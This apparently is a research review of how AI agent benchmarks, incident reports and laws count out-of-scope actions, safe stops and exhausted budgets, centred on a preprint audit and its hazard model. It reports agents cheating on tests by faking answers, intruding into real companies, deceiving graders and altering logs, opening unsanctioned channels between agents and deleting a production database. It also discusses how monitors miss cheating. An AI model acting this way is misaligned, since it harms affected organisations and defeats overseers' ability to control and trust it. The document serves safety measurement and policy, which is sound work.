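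Across nine models, the average failure rate ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. Human reviewers confirmed about 94% of the labels in a sample, so a few percentage points of each rate may come from agents that were right to continue. The choice of tasks made a much bigger difference than these labeling errors, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly continuing on 29% of the tasks from one source and 99% of those from another.

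Continuing with an impossible task may waste money without harming anyone. FeasiGen also tests only the decision at the start, so it would not detect the problem METR saw in the Hugging Face transcripts, where agents realized partway through that their task was impossible and continued anyway.

Suppose testers applied all four definitions to an infeasible coding task whose tests contradict its instructions:

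| What the agent does | Unauthorized effect | Impossible pass | Blocked action | Wrongly continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says at the start that the task is infeasible, and stops | No | No | No | No |
| Works honestly until its budget runs out | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tries a forbidden server, is refused and gives up | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changes a forbidden database but fails the tests | Yes | No | No | Yes |
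| Writes code that recognizes the tests and fakes the answers | No | Yes | No | Yes |

No run counts as a failure under all four definitions. The agent that damaged a database and the one that harmlessly ran out of time would both pass ImpossibleBench and fail FeasiGen.

### Two failure rates from one experiment

A single experiment can support two quite different failure rates. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) had two openly available models make transfers in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a payment to get around the limit. They ran each prompt once in a version of the bank that blocked forbidden transfers and once in a version that let them through.

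On prompts that required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases, and one took effect in 41%. Yu and colleagues say the first figure comes from the blocking version of the bank and the second from the permissive version. If so, the two rates come from separate runs of the same prompts, and it's unclear why so many attempts failed in the version that was supposed to allow them.

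Their sample sizes suggest a simpler explanation. Each version of the bank had 50 runs of this type, and 41% of 50 is 20.5, which can't be a number of runs. Both percentages do work with the total of 100 runs from the two versions. On that reading, the model broke the rules in 82 of 100 runs, and 41 of these violations took effect. They could do so only in the 50 permissive runs, so the effect rate there would also have been 82%:

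82% attempt rate × 50% boundary yield = 41% effect rate

The yield would then be 50% because the researchers blocked forbidden transfers in half the runs. As with the invented database agent, the attempt rate is the better guide to the model. The 41% figure is accurate for violations that went through, but it wouldn't apply to a bank whose controls worked more or less than half the time.

According to *Mind the GAP* (2026), AgentHarm measures both refusals and completed harm on the same runs, but not how often an agent refuses in its text and calls the forbidden tool anyway. A tester who read only the text would count such a run as safe.

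### Checking the environment or asking a judge

Testers also have to choose how to detect a failure. One method is to check the state of the environment. In Ying and colleagues' study, a program compares each action with the operator's permissions and records whether the action changed anything. The same run always gets the same label, whatever the agent says about what it did.

A program that checks an agent's work can still apply a bad rule. Davidovich and colleagues found that Terminal-Bench, the coding benchmark they built theirs on, wrongly failed some runs and wrongly passed others. Five of its checks required incidental details, such as one exact installation folder. When the researchers relaxed one of these checks, the success rate on that task under the strictest settings rose from 0% to 81%. On another task, 13 runs passed by submitting the expected number, although in at least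 one of them the agent had never obtained the data it was meant to count.

*ScopeBench* (2026) places a secret outside the agent's permitted scope and treats its appearance in the agent's answer as proof that the agent went outside that scope. This works only if the agent can't reach the secret by a permitted route, so the maintainers check every task for such routes before adding it.

An unchanged environment can also be ambiguous, because it doesn't show whether the agent held back or a control stopped it. The tests in *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore trace each forbidden proposal from the request to the final state. A run that fails because the software refused the proposal then counts as evidence that the control works.

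The other method is to have a model read the record of a run and judge it. A judge can assess things that leave no trace in the environment, such as whether the agent misled someone. But a model may favor its own runs when it is the judge. In Li and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.4 judged the AgentHarm runs, including its own, and tied for the best score. ODCV-Bench reduces this risk by taking the median rating from four judges and leaving out any judge from the same family as the model under test.

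ImpossibleBench can measure how much cheating judges miss, because an agent can pass its altered tests only by cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that model-based monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programming problems, but only 42% to 65% on larger software projects. At the lower detection rates, a monitor would report GPT-5's 54% cheating rate as 23% to 35%, ignoring false alarms.

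Ying and colleagues labeled runs with both a program and a model judge. The judge was not shown the program's labels but agreed with them on all 500 runs in two of the experiments. It was a separate copy of one of the models being tested. More importantly, it was given the operator's rules and the final state of the environment, which made its job much easier than finding a subtle cheat in a large codebase. The perfect agreement is therefore weak evidence of how well judges work elsewhere.

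### Which differences are worth keeping

Combining these benchmarks into a single score would be a mistake, because they detect problems with different remedies, and a developer who saw only the average would not know which remedy to try. Keeping the limits in the agent's summary eliminated violations in Ying and colleagues' later experiments, but it would not have helped GPT-5, which cheated on ImpossibleBench while it could still see its instructions. Letting the agent flag a task for a human helped GPT-5 a great deal, but it would probably have done less for an agent that no longer knew it needed approval.

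Even within one benchmark, similar overall violation rates can reflect different mistakes. *CoSec* (2026) finds this when testing how agents respond to changes in their permissions. In one setup with a GLM model, 21 of 50 classified failures came from trusting restricted content because its source was familiar. In another GLM setup, the largest group (23 of 72) came from continuing earlier work after the permissions had changed.

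Some benchmarks also count too much caution as a failure. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) measures permission, task completion and cost separately, because a banking agent that blocks every customer referral prevents permitted referrals as well as unjustified ones. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests agents in pairs of situations that differ in what the requester is allowed to do, so agents can't easily score well by always acting or always refusing. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) reports that its main finding about consent is the opposite of a neighboring benchmark's, in which agents failed to ask permission before critical actions. If a developer trained an agent to ask more often because of the neighboring benchmark's result, the agent might do worse on *SteerBench-Work*.

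Benchmarks therefore have good reason to count different things. One team can reasonably count effects while another counts attempts, and testers need both feasible and infeasible tasks. It's less clear that a benchmark should measure only harm, as 24 of the 40 do. A benchmark can focus on harm, but without a task completion rate, readers can't distinguish a careful agent from one too incompetent to do damage.

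Missing documentation has no such justification. Li and colleagues' table covers 40 benchmarks and five related resources, and for 26 of these 45 entries they could not fill in at least one basic detail, such as the number of tasks or tools. A sentence giving the number of runs behind each percentage would have resolved the uncertainty over Yu and colleagues' 41%, which has nothing to do with what they chose to measure. Readers also need to know whether the agent could see the rules, whether it had a way to stop, and what happened to blocked attempts.

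Boundary-Bench counts the seven impossible tasks as failures for every agent. This would be misleading if nobody had identified them, but Davidovich and colleagues also publish the results without those tasks. Excluding them raises each agent's success rate under the strictest settings by 3.4 to 5.8 percentage points.

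## An audit of 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations

Benchmark results can be compared with an incident only if both records describe a run in the same terms, and publishing the results with and without the impossible tasks does not achieve this. In an autumn 2026 preprint, Bouke proposed a small probability model to provide such terms, then checked how many of the model's quantities were published in 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations.

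### Four things that can happen at each attempt

Bouke divides a run into attempts. An attempt can be a tool call, a turn or a complete try at the task, as long as the tester chooses one unit and keeps to it. At each attempt, one of four things happens:

- the agent completes the task within scope, with probability s
- it makes a safe stop, with probability g
- it escapes, meaning that an out-of-scope attempt takes effect, with probability e
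- none of these happens, and the run continues

Statisticians call each probability a hazard, meaning that it applies only to runs that have reached that attempt. The three are competing hazards, because a run that has ended in one way cannot end in another.

The escape hazard is itself a product:

e = a × b

Here a is the probability that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt, and b is the boundary yield. A blocked attempt doesn't end the run, so the agent can try again. Two invented agents show why Bouke separates the two factors:

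| | a | b | e | Blocked attempts per effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often tries, behind good controls | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 9 |
| Seldom tries, with no controls | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |

Both agents escape in 5% of attempts, so they look the same in a record of effects alone. The owner of the first agent should find out why it keeps leaving its scope, and perhaps retrain or replace it, since the controls already stop it nine times in ten. The owner of the second should start with the controls. On a system without controls, the first agent would escape in half of its attempts and the second still in 5%.

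Real agents can resemble the first row. In an experiment by Ivanov (2025) that Bouke cites, one model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs, and only three of those 23 runs had an effect. Counted by runs, a was 92% (23/25) and b was 13% (3/23).

### How the risk grows with the budget

Suppose that the hazards stay the same at every attempt, and let h = s + g + e be the probability that an attempt ends the run. The run is still going after t − 1 attempts with probability (1 − h)^(t − 1), so it ends in an escape at exactly attempt t with probability e(1 − h)^(t − 1). Adding these terms up over a budget of K attempts gives:

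probability of escape within K attempts = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the run has ended at all, and e/h is the share of endings that are escapes. Four sets of hazards show how the parts interact:

| s | g | e | Escape within 10 attempts | Within 100 | With no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 9.1% | 43.4% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 44.6% | 50.0% | 50% |
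| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 9.6% | 63.4% | 100% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 7.7% | 16.6% | 16.7% |

The first two agents look very different after ten attempts, but given enough time both escape in half of their runs, because each is as likely to escape as to finish. The third has an infeasible task and never stops, so it will eventually escape, however small e is, unless the budget runs out first. In the last row, the same agent has a 5% chance of stopping safely at each attempt, which limits the risk of escape to one in six.

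The benefit of stopping is hard to detect in a short test. After ten attempts, the last two agents differ by two percentage points, and a tester would need thousands of runs to measure that gap reliably. The gap grows to 47 points after 100 attempts.

An operator can also use the formula to work out how many attempts to allow. If the operator will accept a 5% risk of escape, the first agent can have five attempts (4.8%) but not six (5.7%). The second can't have any, because a single attempt already carries a 10% risk. Bouke calls this limit "model-conditional" because it holds only if the hazards are right and stay constant.

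### Why an exhausted budget is not a failure

When an agent uses up ten attempts, the tester knows that it did not finish, stop or escape in those ten, but not what it would have done on an eleventh. Statisticians call this censoring. For example, a patient still alive when a medical trial ends is a censored case, and the doctors would be wrong to record either a death or a cure.

In the first row of the table, 82% of runs are still unfinished after ten attempts. A tester who counts both these runs and the escapes as failures will report a 91% failure rate. If the tester reports only the violations, the figure is 9%, which makes the agent look much safer than it would be with ten times the budget.

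The usual remedy is to calculate each hazard from the runs that are still going. Suppose 60 runs reach the sixth attempt and three escape there. The hazard at that attempt is 3 in 60, or 5%. If another 40 runs had a smaller budget and ended after the fifth attempt, including them in the denominator would wrongly reduce the hazard to 3%.

Other researchers already handle agent runs this way. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents until they make a claim that ends their episode, and treats those that reach step 20 without one as censored. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) sets a censoring time for every task and uses the results to predict how many steps an agent will need to succeed. Both papers deal with one kind of event, but Bouke deals with several, so completed runs must not count as censored, because they can never go on to escape. Counting them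 as censored would give the second agent in the table a 65% chance of escape within ten attempts, when the correct figure is 44.6%.

This assumes that the runs the tester cut off would have gone on like the others. That may be false if an agent knows its budget and takes more risks as the end approaches. It may also be false if the limit is in tokens or minutes, since the agents that hit it first may be the ones that are stuck. AISI found that newer models benefit disproportionately from extra computation, so a fixed budget can understate their abilities more than those of older models. AISI's finding concerns ability, but a short test will also miss escapes that happen late in a run.

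### What the 22 incident reports contain

Bouke searched preprint listings, conference proceedings and the publications of developers and safety institutes for incidents and evaluations dated from 1 January 2025 to 26 September 2026. Bouke used the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor only to find original documents. Bouke also followed citations in both directions, and stopped after two rounds in a row turned up nothing new.

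To qualify, an incident had to involve an agent that used tools and produced or attempted an effect outside its sanctioned scope. It also needed a primary source, such as a report by the developer, the evaluator or a government body. Press coverage could supply dates and context but couldn't qualify an incident alone. Of the 22 incidents, twelve occurred in evaluations, six in internal tests and three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services. One, the deletion of a production database, occurred in ordinary deployment.

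Bouke found six incidents in which the agent could not have completed its task within scope. Nine reports leave this unclear. The gap is serious because on an infeasible task s is zero, and only a safe stop or the end of the budget can prevent an escape.

Thirteen reports say that the agent continued instead of stopping, and five don't mention stopping at all. The other four are hard to classify:

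- Google's Gemini broke into real systems three times in exercises run by Irregular, and stopped each time once it recognized that the target was real.
- Anthropic's internal research model backed off after it had already entered another company's systems.
- An early Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort, but its harness did not carry out the command.
- In a test of Claude Opus 4, the model contacted regulators and the media on its own initiative. The operator had not allowed this, so Bouke counts it as an escape, although the model was, in a sense, asking humans for help.

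Bouke treats Gemini's behavior as a safe stop, but Gemini had already entered the systems by then. In the model, a run ends at its first out-of-scope effect, so the stop came too late to count, as it did for Anthropic's research model. For the Opus 4.6 case, Bouke adds another quantity, the agent's tendency to try to stop. This can be high even when the software ignores the agent's request to stop, which makes g zero.

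In 20 of the 22 incidents, the agent reached or changed something outside its scope. The other two were experiments in sealed environments. Bouke concludes that loss of control often occurred when persistent agents worked in permissive environments, and finds that agents had open internet access in 19 cases. The reports seldom mention failed attempts, so the 20 in 22 is not a boundary yield, and Bouke does not estimate a or b from the incidents.

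In all seven incidents that involved several agents, the agents improvised a shared channel that nobody had meant to give them, such as an internal software package store or a disused public wiki.

### What the 102 evaluations measure

For evaluations, Bouke required that an agent act over more than one step and that the testers measure something relevant, such as unauthorized actions, stopping on an infeasible task or exhausted budgets. This ruled out benchmarks that check only whether a model refuses a single request. The 102 that remained record the following:

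| What the evaluation records | Number of 102 |
|---|---|
| Out-of-scope effect or specification violation | 87 |
| Safe stop as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Both of these | 20 |
| Blocked attempts separately from effects, at least in part | 23 |
| Exhausted budgets separately from failures, at least in part | 20 |
| Every step of each run, published in full | 20 |

The 87 evaluations mix out-of-scope effects with specification violations, a form of reward hacking. Bouke did not separate the two, so we can't tell from the audit how many evaluations measure escapes in the strict sense. Testers checked the environment for the violation in 39 of the 87, used a judge in 21, and did both in 23.

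Bouke classified 79 of the 102 evaluations as not separating runs that exhausted their budget from runs that failed. This group includes evaluations whose documents didn't mention the distinction, so some of the 79 teams may have kept separate counts without publishing them. For 90 evaluations, Bouke could not determine whether the agent had information about its budget.

The evaluations also use 17 different units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute of clock time. For an agent that makes six calls a minute, a 1% hazard per tool call is a hazard of nearly 6% per minute. The model therefore gives the evaluations a common structure but doesn't put their results on the same scale.

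Estimating hazards attempt by attempt requires records of individual steps, which only 26 evaluations had released. Among these, Bouke could recover the escape hazard in 11, sometimes only by relabeling the records, and the safe-stop hazard in three. None met all the conditions. A study of reasoning effort came closest, but Bouke seems to have misread it.

### Why 840 runs contained no violations

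OpenAI found that agents could be more likely to join the unsanctioned message board when allowed to reason for longer. Bouke estimated from OpenAI's chart that the rate was about zero at the three lowest of seven effort settings and rose to about 7% at the highest. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) found no violations at either low or maximum effort.

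Two versions of GPT-5.6, called Terra and Sol, worked on 14 office tasks, such as processing refunds or coding invoices. Each task had a target that the agent could not reach within the rules, and the agent had access to a forbidden tool that would reach it. The maximum effort setting raised the typical amount of reasoning about fivefold. No agent called the forbidden tool in any of the 840 runs, including 30 in which the agent learned, while it could still use the tool, that doing so would count.

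Bouke uses the boundary yield, b, to reconcile the two results. On this reading, Xu and Wu's tasks were feasible, and the software blocked the forbidden tools, so b was zero and no violation could have appeared however often the agents tried. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks and a boundary they could get through.

The reasoning is valid, but it doesn't fit the experiment. The targets were out of reach, the forbidden tool worked, and Xu and Wu counted calls to the tool whether or not they had any effect. Finding none means that a was close to zero, whatever b was. Elsewhere in the audit, Bouke credits the study with recording attempted as well as effected calls, which is hard to square with the claim that a could have had any value. (Bouke cites the study under a different title, and an earlier version may have described the tasks less clearly.)

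Bouke also points out that agents investigated the rules more at maximum effort, and takes this as a sign of out-of-scope attempts that the violation count misses. For Terra, the share of runs in which the agent investigated the rules rose from 48% to 73% where doing so would reveal an exploitable gap, and from 39% to 79% where it would reveal nothing. But the agents did this with a tool they had permission to use, and examining a rule is within scope even if the agent is looking for a way around it.

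Under the model, the length of the runs is a better explanation. Xu and Wu allowed 20 turns, or 32 for the scenarios they reran, while some of OpenAI's agents could work for days. Suppose an agent had a constant 1-in-10,000 chance of making an out-of-scope attempt at each turn. The expected number of attempts in 840 runs of 20 turns would be less than two, with a 19% chance of none. In a run of 1,000 turns, the same agent would have about a 10% chance of making at least one. The zero and OpenAI's 7% could therefore both come from agents with the same small chance of an attempt at each turn.

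Other differences probably matter too. Xu and Wu stated the prohibition in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and put no outside pressure on the agents. They suggest that more effort is most likely to cause violations where rules are implicit, outdated or in conflict with incentives. That can't fully explain what happened at Hugging Face, because many of those agents wrote that the attack was out of scope. In an ordinary coding benchmark, though, GPT-5.6 Sol read the change containing the official solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at very high effort, according to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026). Whether that was a violation depends on what the task allowed.

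The zero also rests on only 84 runs with Terra or 56 with Sol for each combination of model, effort and task version, so it is compatible with true rates of up to 3.5% for Terra and 5.2% for Sol. Xu and Wu also needed 972 attempts to complete their 840 runs, because they replaced runs that had exhausted the budget or were otherwise invalid, and reran two whole scenarios with more turns. None of the 132 discarded attempts, 89 of which were at maximum effort, contained a forbidden call, so the replacements didn't create the zero. In an experiment where some agents did misbehave, discarding exhausted runs could hide much of the misbehavior, because an agent that is stuck has the most reason to try something else. Keeping such runs as censored cases avoids the problem.

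### What Bouke wants reports to include

The audit's gaps became two lists of minimum fields, one for each kind of record:

| Subject | Evaluations | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Not on the list | Whether the agent could have completed the task within scope |
| Stopping | Rate of safe stops or requests for help, separate from failures | Whether the agent had a way to stop, and whether it used it or tried to |
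| Budget | Attempt unit, size, whether the agent knows it, share of runs that exhausted it | Not on the list |
| Boundary | Out-of-scope attempts separately from effects | Type of weakness, such as open internet access or an exposed credential |
| Several agents | Not on the list | Number of agents and any channel they shared |
| Dates | Not on the list | Event, detection and disclosure |
| Logs | Every step, or at least counts of events at each attempt | Not on the list |

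Developers could report most of this with little effort, since the facts are already in the logs or known to the staff. The incident list includes the kind of weakness in the boundary that let the agent through, but not how many attempts the environment blocked, so a report could meet the standard and still not let readers separate a from b. The list also omits the number of other runs, although evaluators could often supply both numbers.

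A more detailed record, with one row for every attempt, would fill these gaps. Each row would identify the run, the model and any group of agents involved, and give the budget, whether the agent knew the budget, and whether the task was feasible. It would also record the type of event, whether an out-of-scope attempt took effect, whether the agent tried to stop and if so whether the software stopped it, and whether a monitor intervened. For the invented database agent, one row might show that on the sixth of 20 attempts at an infeasible task, the agent tried to connect to production and was refused, so the attempt had no effect, and that the agent did not try to stop.

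Every row also records the task or group that a run shares with others, so an analyst can account for runs that influenced each other, as the runs at Hugging Face did. Bouke has written software that calculates the hazards from such records, but has tested it only for correctness, on a trial run with a small model. It has not yet produced any findings about how agents behave.

### How far to trust the counts

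The audit is a preprint by one author, Bouke, who acknowledges having devised the model and chosen the questions to suit it. This makes "no evaluation meets all the conditions" a weaker criticism, since most of these benchmarks were not designed to estimate hazards. A test of whether an agent obeys harmful requests can be sound without infeasible tasks. The counts for exhausted budgets and blocked attempts matter more, because readers need that information to interpret almost any failure rate, with or without Bouke's model.

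Feasibility, the judgment at the center of the theory, is also the least reliable. A second coder, who could not see the first set of answers, agreed with it on feasibility for only 55% of the incidents, or a kappa of 0.33 after correcting for chance. Agreement was 77% (kappa 0.62) for safe stopping and 86% (0.74) for coordination between agents. Bouke explains that nearly all the disagreements about feasibility were between a definite answer and "unknown", and attributes this to vague reports. That is plausible, but the classifications of the six infeasible incidents and the nine unknown ones remain uncertain.

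Bouke lists the task in the AISI incident as infeasible, although the faulty prompts only made it seem infeasible to some agents. The agent's belief about feasibility may matter more for predicting its behavior than whether the task is actually feasible, but a single yes/no field can't record both.

A third round of coding covered 550 answers across 50 of the evaluations and overturned the first coder's answer in 108 cases, about one in five. The other 52 evaluations had only one coder, so they may contain a similar share of errors. Bouke also recalculated the totals, resolving every answer marked partial or undetermined one way and then the other. As many as 44 evaluations could treat safe stopping as an outcome in its own right, and 90 could merge exhaustion with failure. This recalculation doesn't account for confident answers that were wrong.

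The incident counts depend on what counts as one row. Anthropic's four incidents take up four rows, while a set of cases from METR's frontier risk report takes up one. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists such cases separately and includes at least 26, 21 of them from Anthropic's own documents about its models. If all 26 met Bouke's criteria, listing them individually would more than double the table and could change every percentage drawn from it. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behavior, but Bouke includes two.

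The single deployment case also doesn't show that agents rarely go wrong in ordinary use. The AI Incident Database's *ai agent systems* page lists at least two events missing from Bouke's table. In one, OpenAI's Operator reportedly made an unauthorized purchase for $31.43. In the other, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted most of the files in a startup founder's home directory. Reports of such events tend to come from customers and journalists, so the primary-source requirement probably excludes many of them. Kumar and colleagues, who accepted a wider range of sources, found 38 cases in which a generative agent failed without an attacker.

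### Where the model's assumptions fail

Both a and b depend on the agent and its environment, although Bouke suggests publishing a for each model, measured in an environment where the testers have fixed the yield.

The boundary yield depends on the agent's skill. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a previously unknown software vulnerability, and a less capable model would have had a yield near zero at the same barrier. A company that measured b with last year's model could therefore badly overestimate how well its controls will hold against this year's model.

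The attempt rate depends on what the environment offers and what it blocks. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the same agents broke their limits far more often when the summary omitted those limits. In 52 of 178 judged violations in *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which measures rule violations by persistent agents, the agent turned to an exception path after the environment had blocked the normal one. Tighter controls can therefore lower b and raise a at the same time, and multiplying an old a by a new b would miss the increase in a. A published attempt rate would need to come with the tasks, instructions and restrictions that produced it.

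The formula also assumes constant hazards, which can make its predictions wrong. Suppose 10% of tasks give the agent a 10% chance of escape at each attempt, and the other 90% give it none. The average hazard at the first attempt is 1%. If the hazard is held at 1% and nothing else ends the runs, the formula predicts escapes in 63% of runs after 100 attempts. The true figure is 10%, because the agent can never escape in the other runs. Mixing feasible and infeasible tasks can therefore make the formula overestimate escapes. It can also underestimate them, since at Hugging Face participation rose sharply once one agent had found a way in. Bouke's software avoids the problem within the tested budget by estimating a separate hazard for every attempt, but it can't estimate hazards beyond that budget.

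The model also treats a safe stop as final. In *HopRefusalBench*, a test of search agents that Bouke discusses, further searching overturned 20% to 67% of initially correct refusals. An agent that says it can't proceed and then carries on hasn't usefully stopped, so testers would have to decide how long a stop must last to count.

Bouke proposes experiments that would test several of these assumptions. In one, researchers would vary the budget and tell only some agents about it, to see whether hazards measured at one budget predict results at another. In another, they would compare isolated agents with agents that have the same total budget but share what they find.

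The preprint appears to have no published replies or revised version yet. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) addresses some of the same questions in 17 preregistered experiments on groups of agents, with 20,111 agents from six leading models. The tasks come from ImpossibleBench, and every agent may write "ABORT" and explain why it can't finish, so a safe stop is always available and easy to count. But the total of 20,111 covers only sessions that submitted work, and each agent had at most 20 tool calls. If some agents used up their calls without submitting anything, leaving them out would discard the censored runs that Bouke's method needs.

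## Legal definitions of a reportable incident, applied to agent failures

Developers can ignore Bouke's list of fields, but governments have begun to require some incident reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California and New York have since passed their own. Each law covers only the failures that meet its definition of an incident, and many of the agent failures described so far meet none of these definitions.

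### What developers must report, to whom and how fast

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full, defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
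- serious harm to property or the environment

Two reporting duties use this definition. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and a voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for them.

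California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). An analysis by a committee of the California State Assembly lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
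- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, under certain conditions

New York adopted the same list when it amended its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

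| | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | With the high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, including 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 August 2025 |
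| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The EU postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026, so Article 73 will have little to apply to before December 2027. In both American states, a developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's 72-hour reporting period can start before the developer has reached a firm conclusion, because the developer only needs to know facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

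The penalties are small for companies of this size. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut New York's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has written non-binding definitions that governments can adopt. Its *Name it to tame it* defines an AI "incident" as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to actual harm, and a "hazard" as an event that is potentially harmful. The listed harms resemble the EU's, but they also include breaches of labour and intellectual property rights, and most don't have to be serious to count. A near miss is therefore a hazard under the OECD's definitions, while the EU's have no term for it.

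### The exception for tests designed to elicit deception

In California and New York, the deception clause is the only part of the definition of a reportable incident that doesn't require harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

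Without the exception, a developer that ran a deliberately provocative test 150 times might have to file a hundred reports with the state, while a developer that never looked for deception would file none. But the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, not all testing. If a model deceives its developer in an ordinary coding test, the developer might have to report it.

The Hugging Face intrusion arguably meets the conditions. Agents planned to deceive OpenAI's grader, and some altered their records, during a test of their ability to attack software. OpenAI could plausibly argue that a benchmark's grader is not one of its "controls or monitoring", or that the episode did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. No court seems to have interpreted the clause. Outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because California exempts such reports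 from its public records law, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill.

The deception must also be directed at the developer. The clause doesn't cover Mythos 5 inventing identities to pressure a GitHub maintainer during AISI's test, because the maintainer was an outsider. It also wouldn't cover an agent that broke into another company but truthfully recorded every step, although the same break-in with a forged log might be reportable.

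According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments to the bill added the requirement that a loss of control result in death or bodily injury. Without that requirement, developers would probably have had to report several of the 2026 intrusions as losses of control, whether or not the agents deceived anyone.

### Four events under each definition

The table applies the definitions as if every law had been in force and had covered the company involved. Most of the answers are uncertain.

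| Event | EU "serious incident" | California and New York "critical safety incident" | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Uncertain: depends on whether the theft was serious harm to property or breached fundamental rights | Uncertain: only the deception clause could apply | Probably an incident |
| Replit deletion | Probably not, if the customer recovered the data | No | Incident |
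| Out-of-scope action confined to a sandbox | No | Usually not, but possible if the agent deceived its developer | At most a hazard |
| Access to the Australian portal | Probably not: no listed harm is known | Probably not: no known deception of OpenAI | Probably a hazard |

The EU's treatment of testing makes it even less clear whether the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI intended a sealed test, but the agents reached real companies. Most of the attacking agents were copies of an unreleased model, but a few were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. OpenAI's clearest obligation under Article 55 might therefore come from the GPT-5.6 Sol copies. The Code of Practice sets a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity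 breaches, which makes a report more likely than the list of harms alone would suggest.

Of the four failures, only the Replit deletion happened to a customer in ordinary use, yet it is the one that California most clearly would not require anyone to report. Nobody was injured, the loss was far below $1 billion, and Replit's agent is not known to have helped deceive the developer of a frontier model. The OECD's monitor lists the deletion as an incident because data was lost. The EU's definition would cover that loss only if it were serious, and Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, which coding assistants normally are not.

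In California and New York, whether the sandboxed action is reportable can depend on why the testers built the sandbox. Suppose an agent deletes part of its own activity log in two tests, one designed to tempt agents into hiding their actions and the other to check whether it can fix a bug. An evaluator would give both runs the same score, but the exception applies only to the first. For the second, the developer has to decide whether the deletion demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

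### Why the laws leave out most near misses

These laws leave out near misses, which aviation safety relies on. Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries, offer a partial defense of this omission. A reporting system can help people learn from failures or hold companies responsible for them, but few try to do both because the two aims call for opposite designs. A company that could be fined has reason not to report an event that harmed nobody. The FAA solved this problem by having NASA collect the reports. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may likewise need separate systems for learning and for accountability.

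California and New York have built only the second kind, apart from the deception clause. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses. If an agent tries to break into a hospital and fails, its developer does not have to report the attempt to anyone under any of the three laws, unless the agent also deceived the developer. Other developers building similar agents can then learn about the attempt only if the first developer chooses to disclose it.

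### What happened at the Australian portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it got past the access controls of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Researchers use this portal to obtain aggregate figures about Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance program. Some accounts date the access to 18 June and others to 19 June, and both are correct because it was early morning on the 19th in eastern Australia and still the 18th in California.

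Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament (dates are Australian):

- 19 June: The agent tries to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and fails. It then gets into the Medicare portal.
- 12 August: By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the event, following a search of billions of evaluation and training runs.
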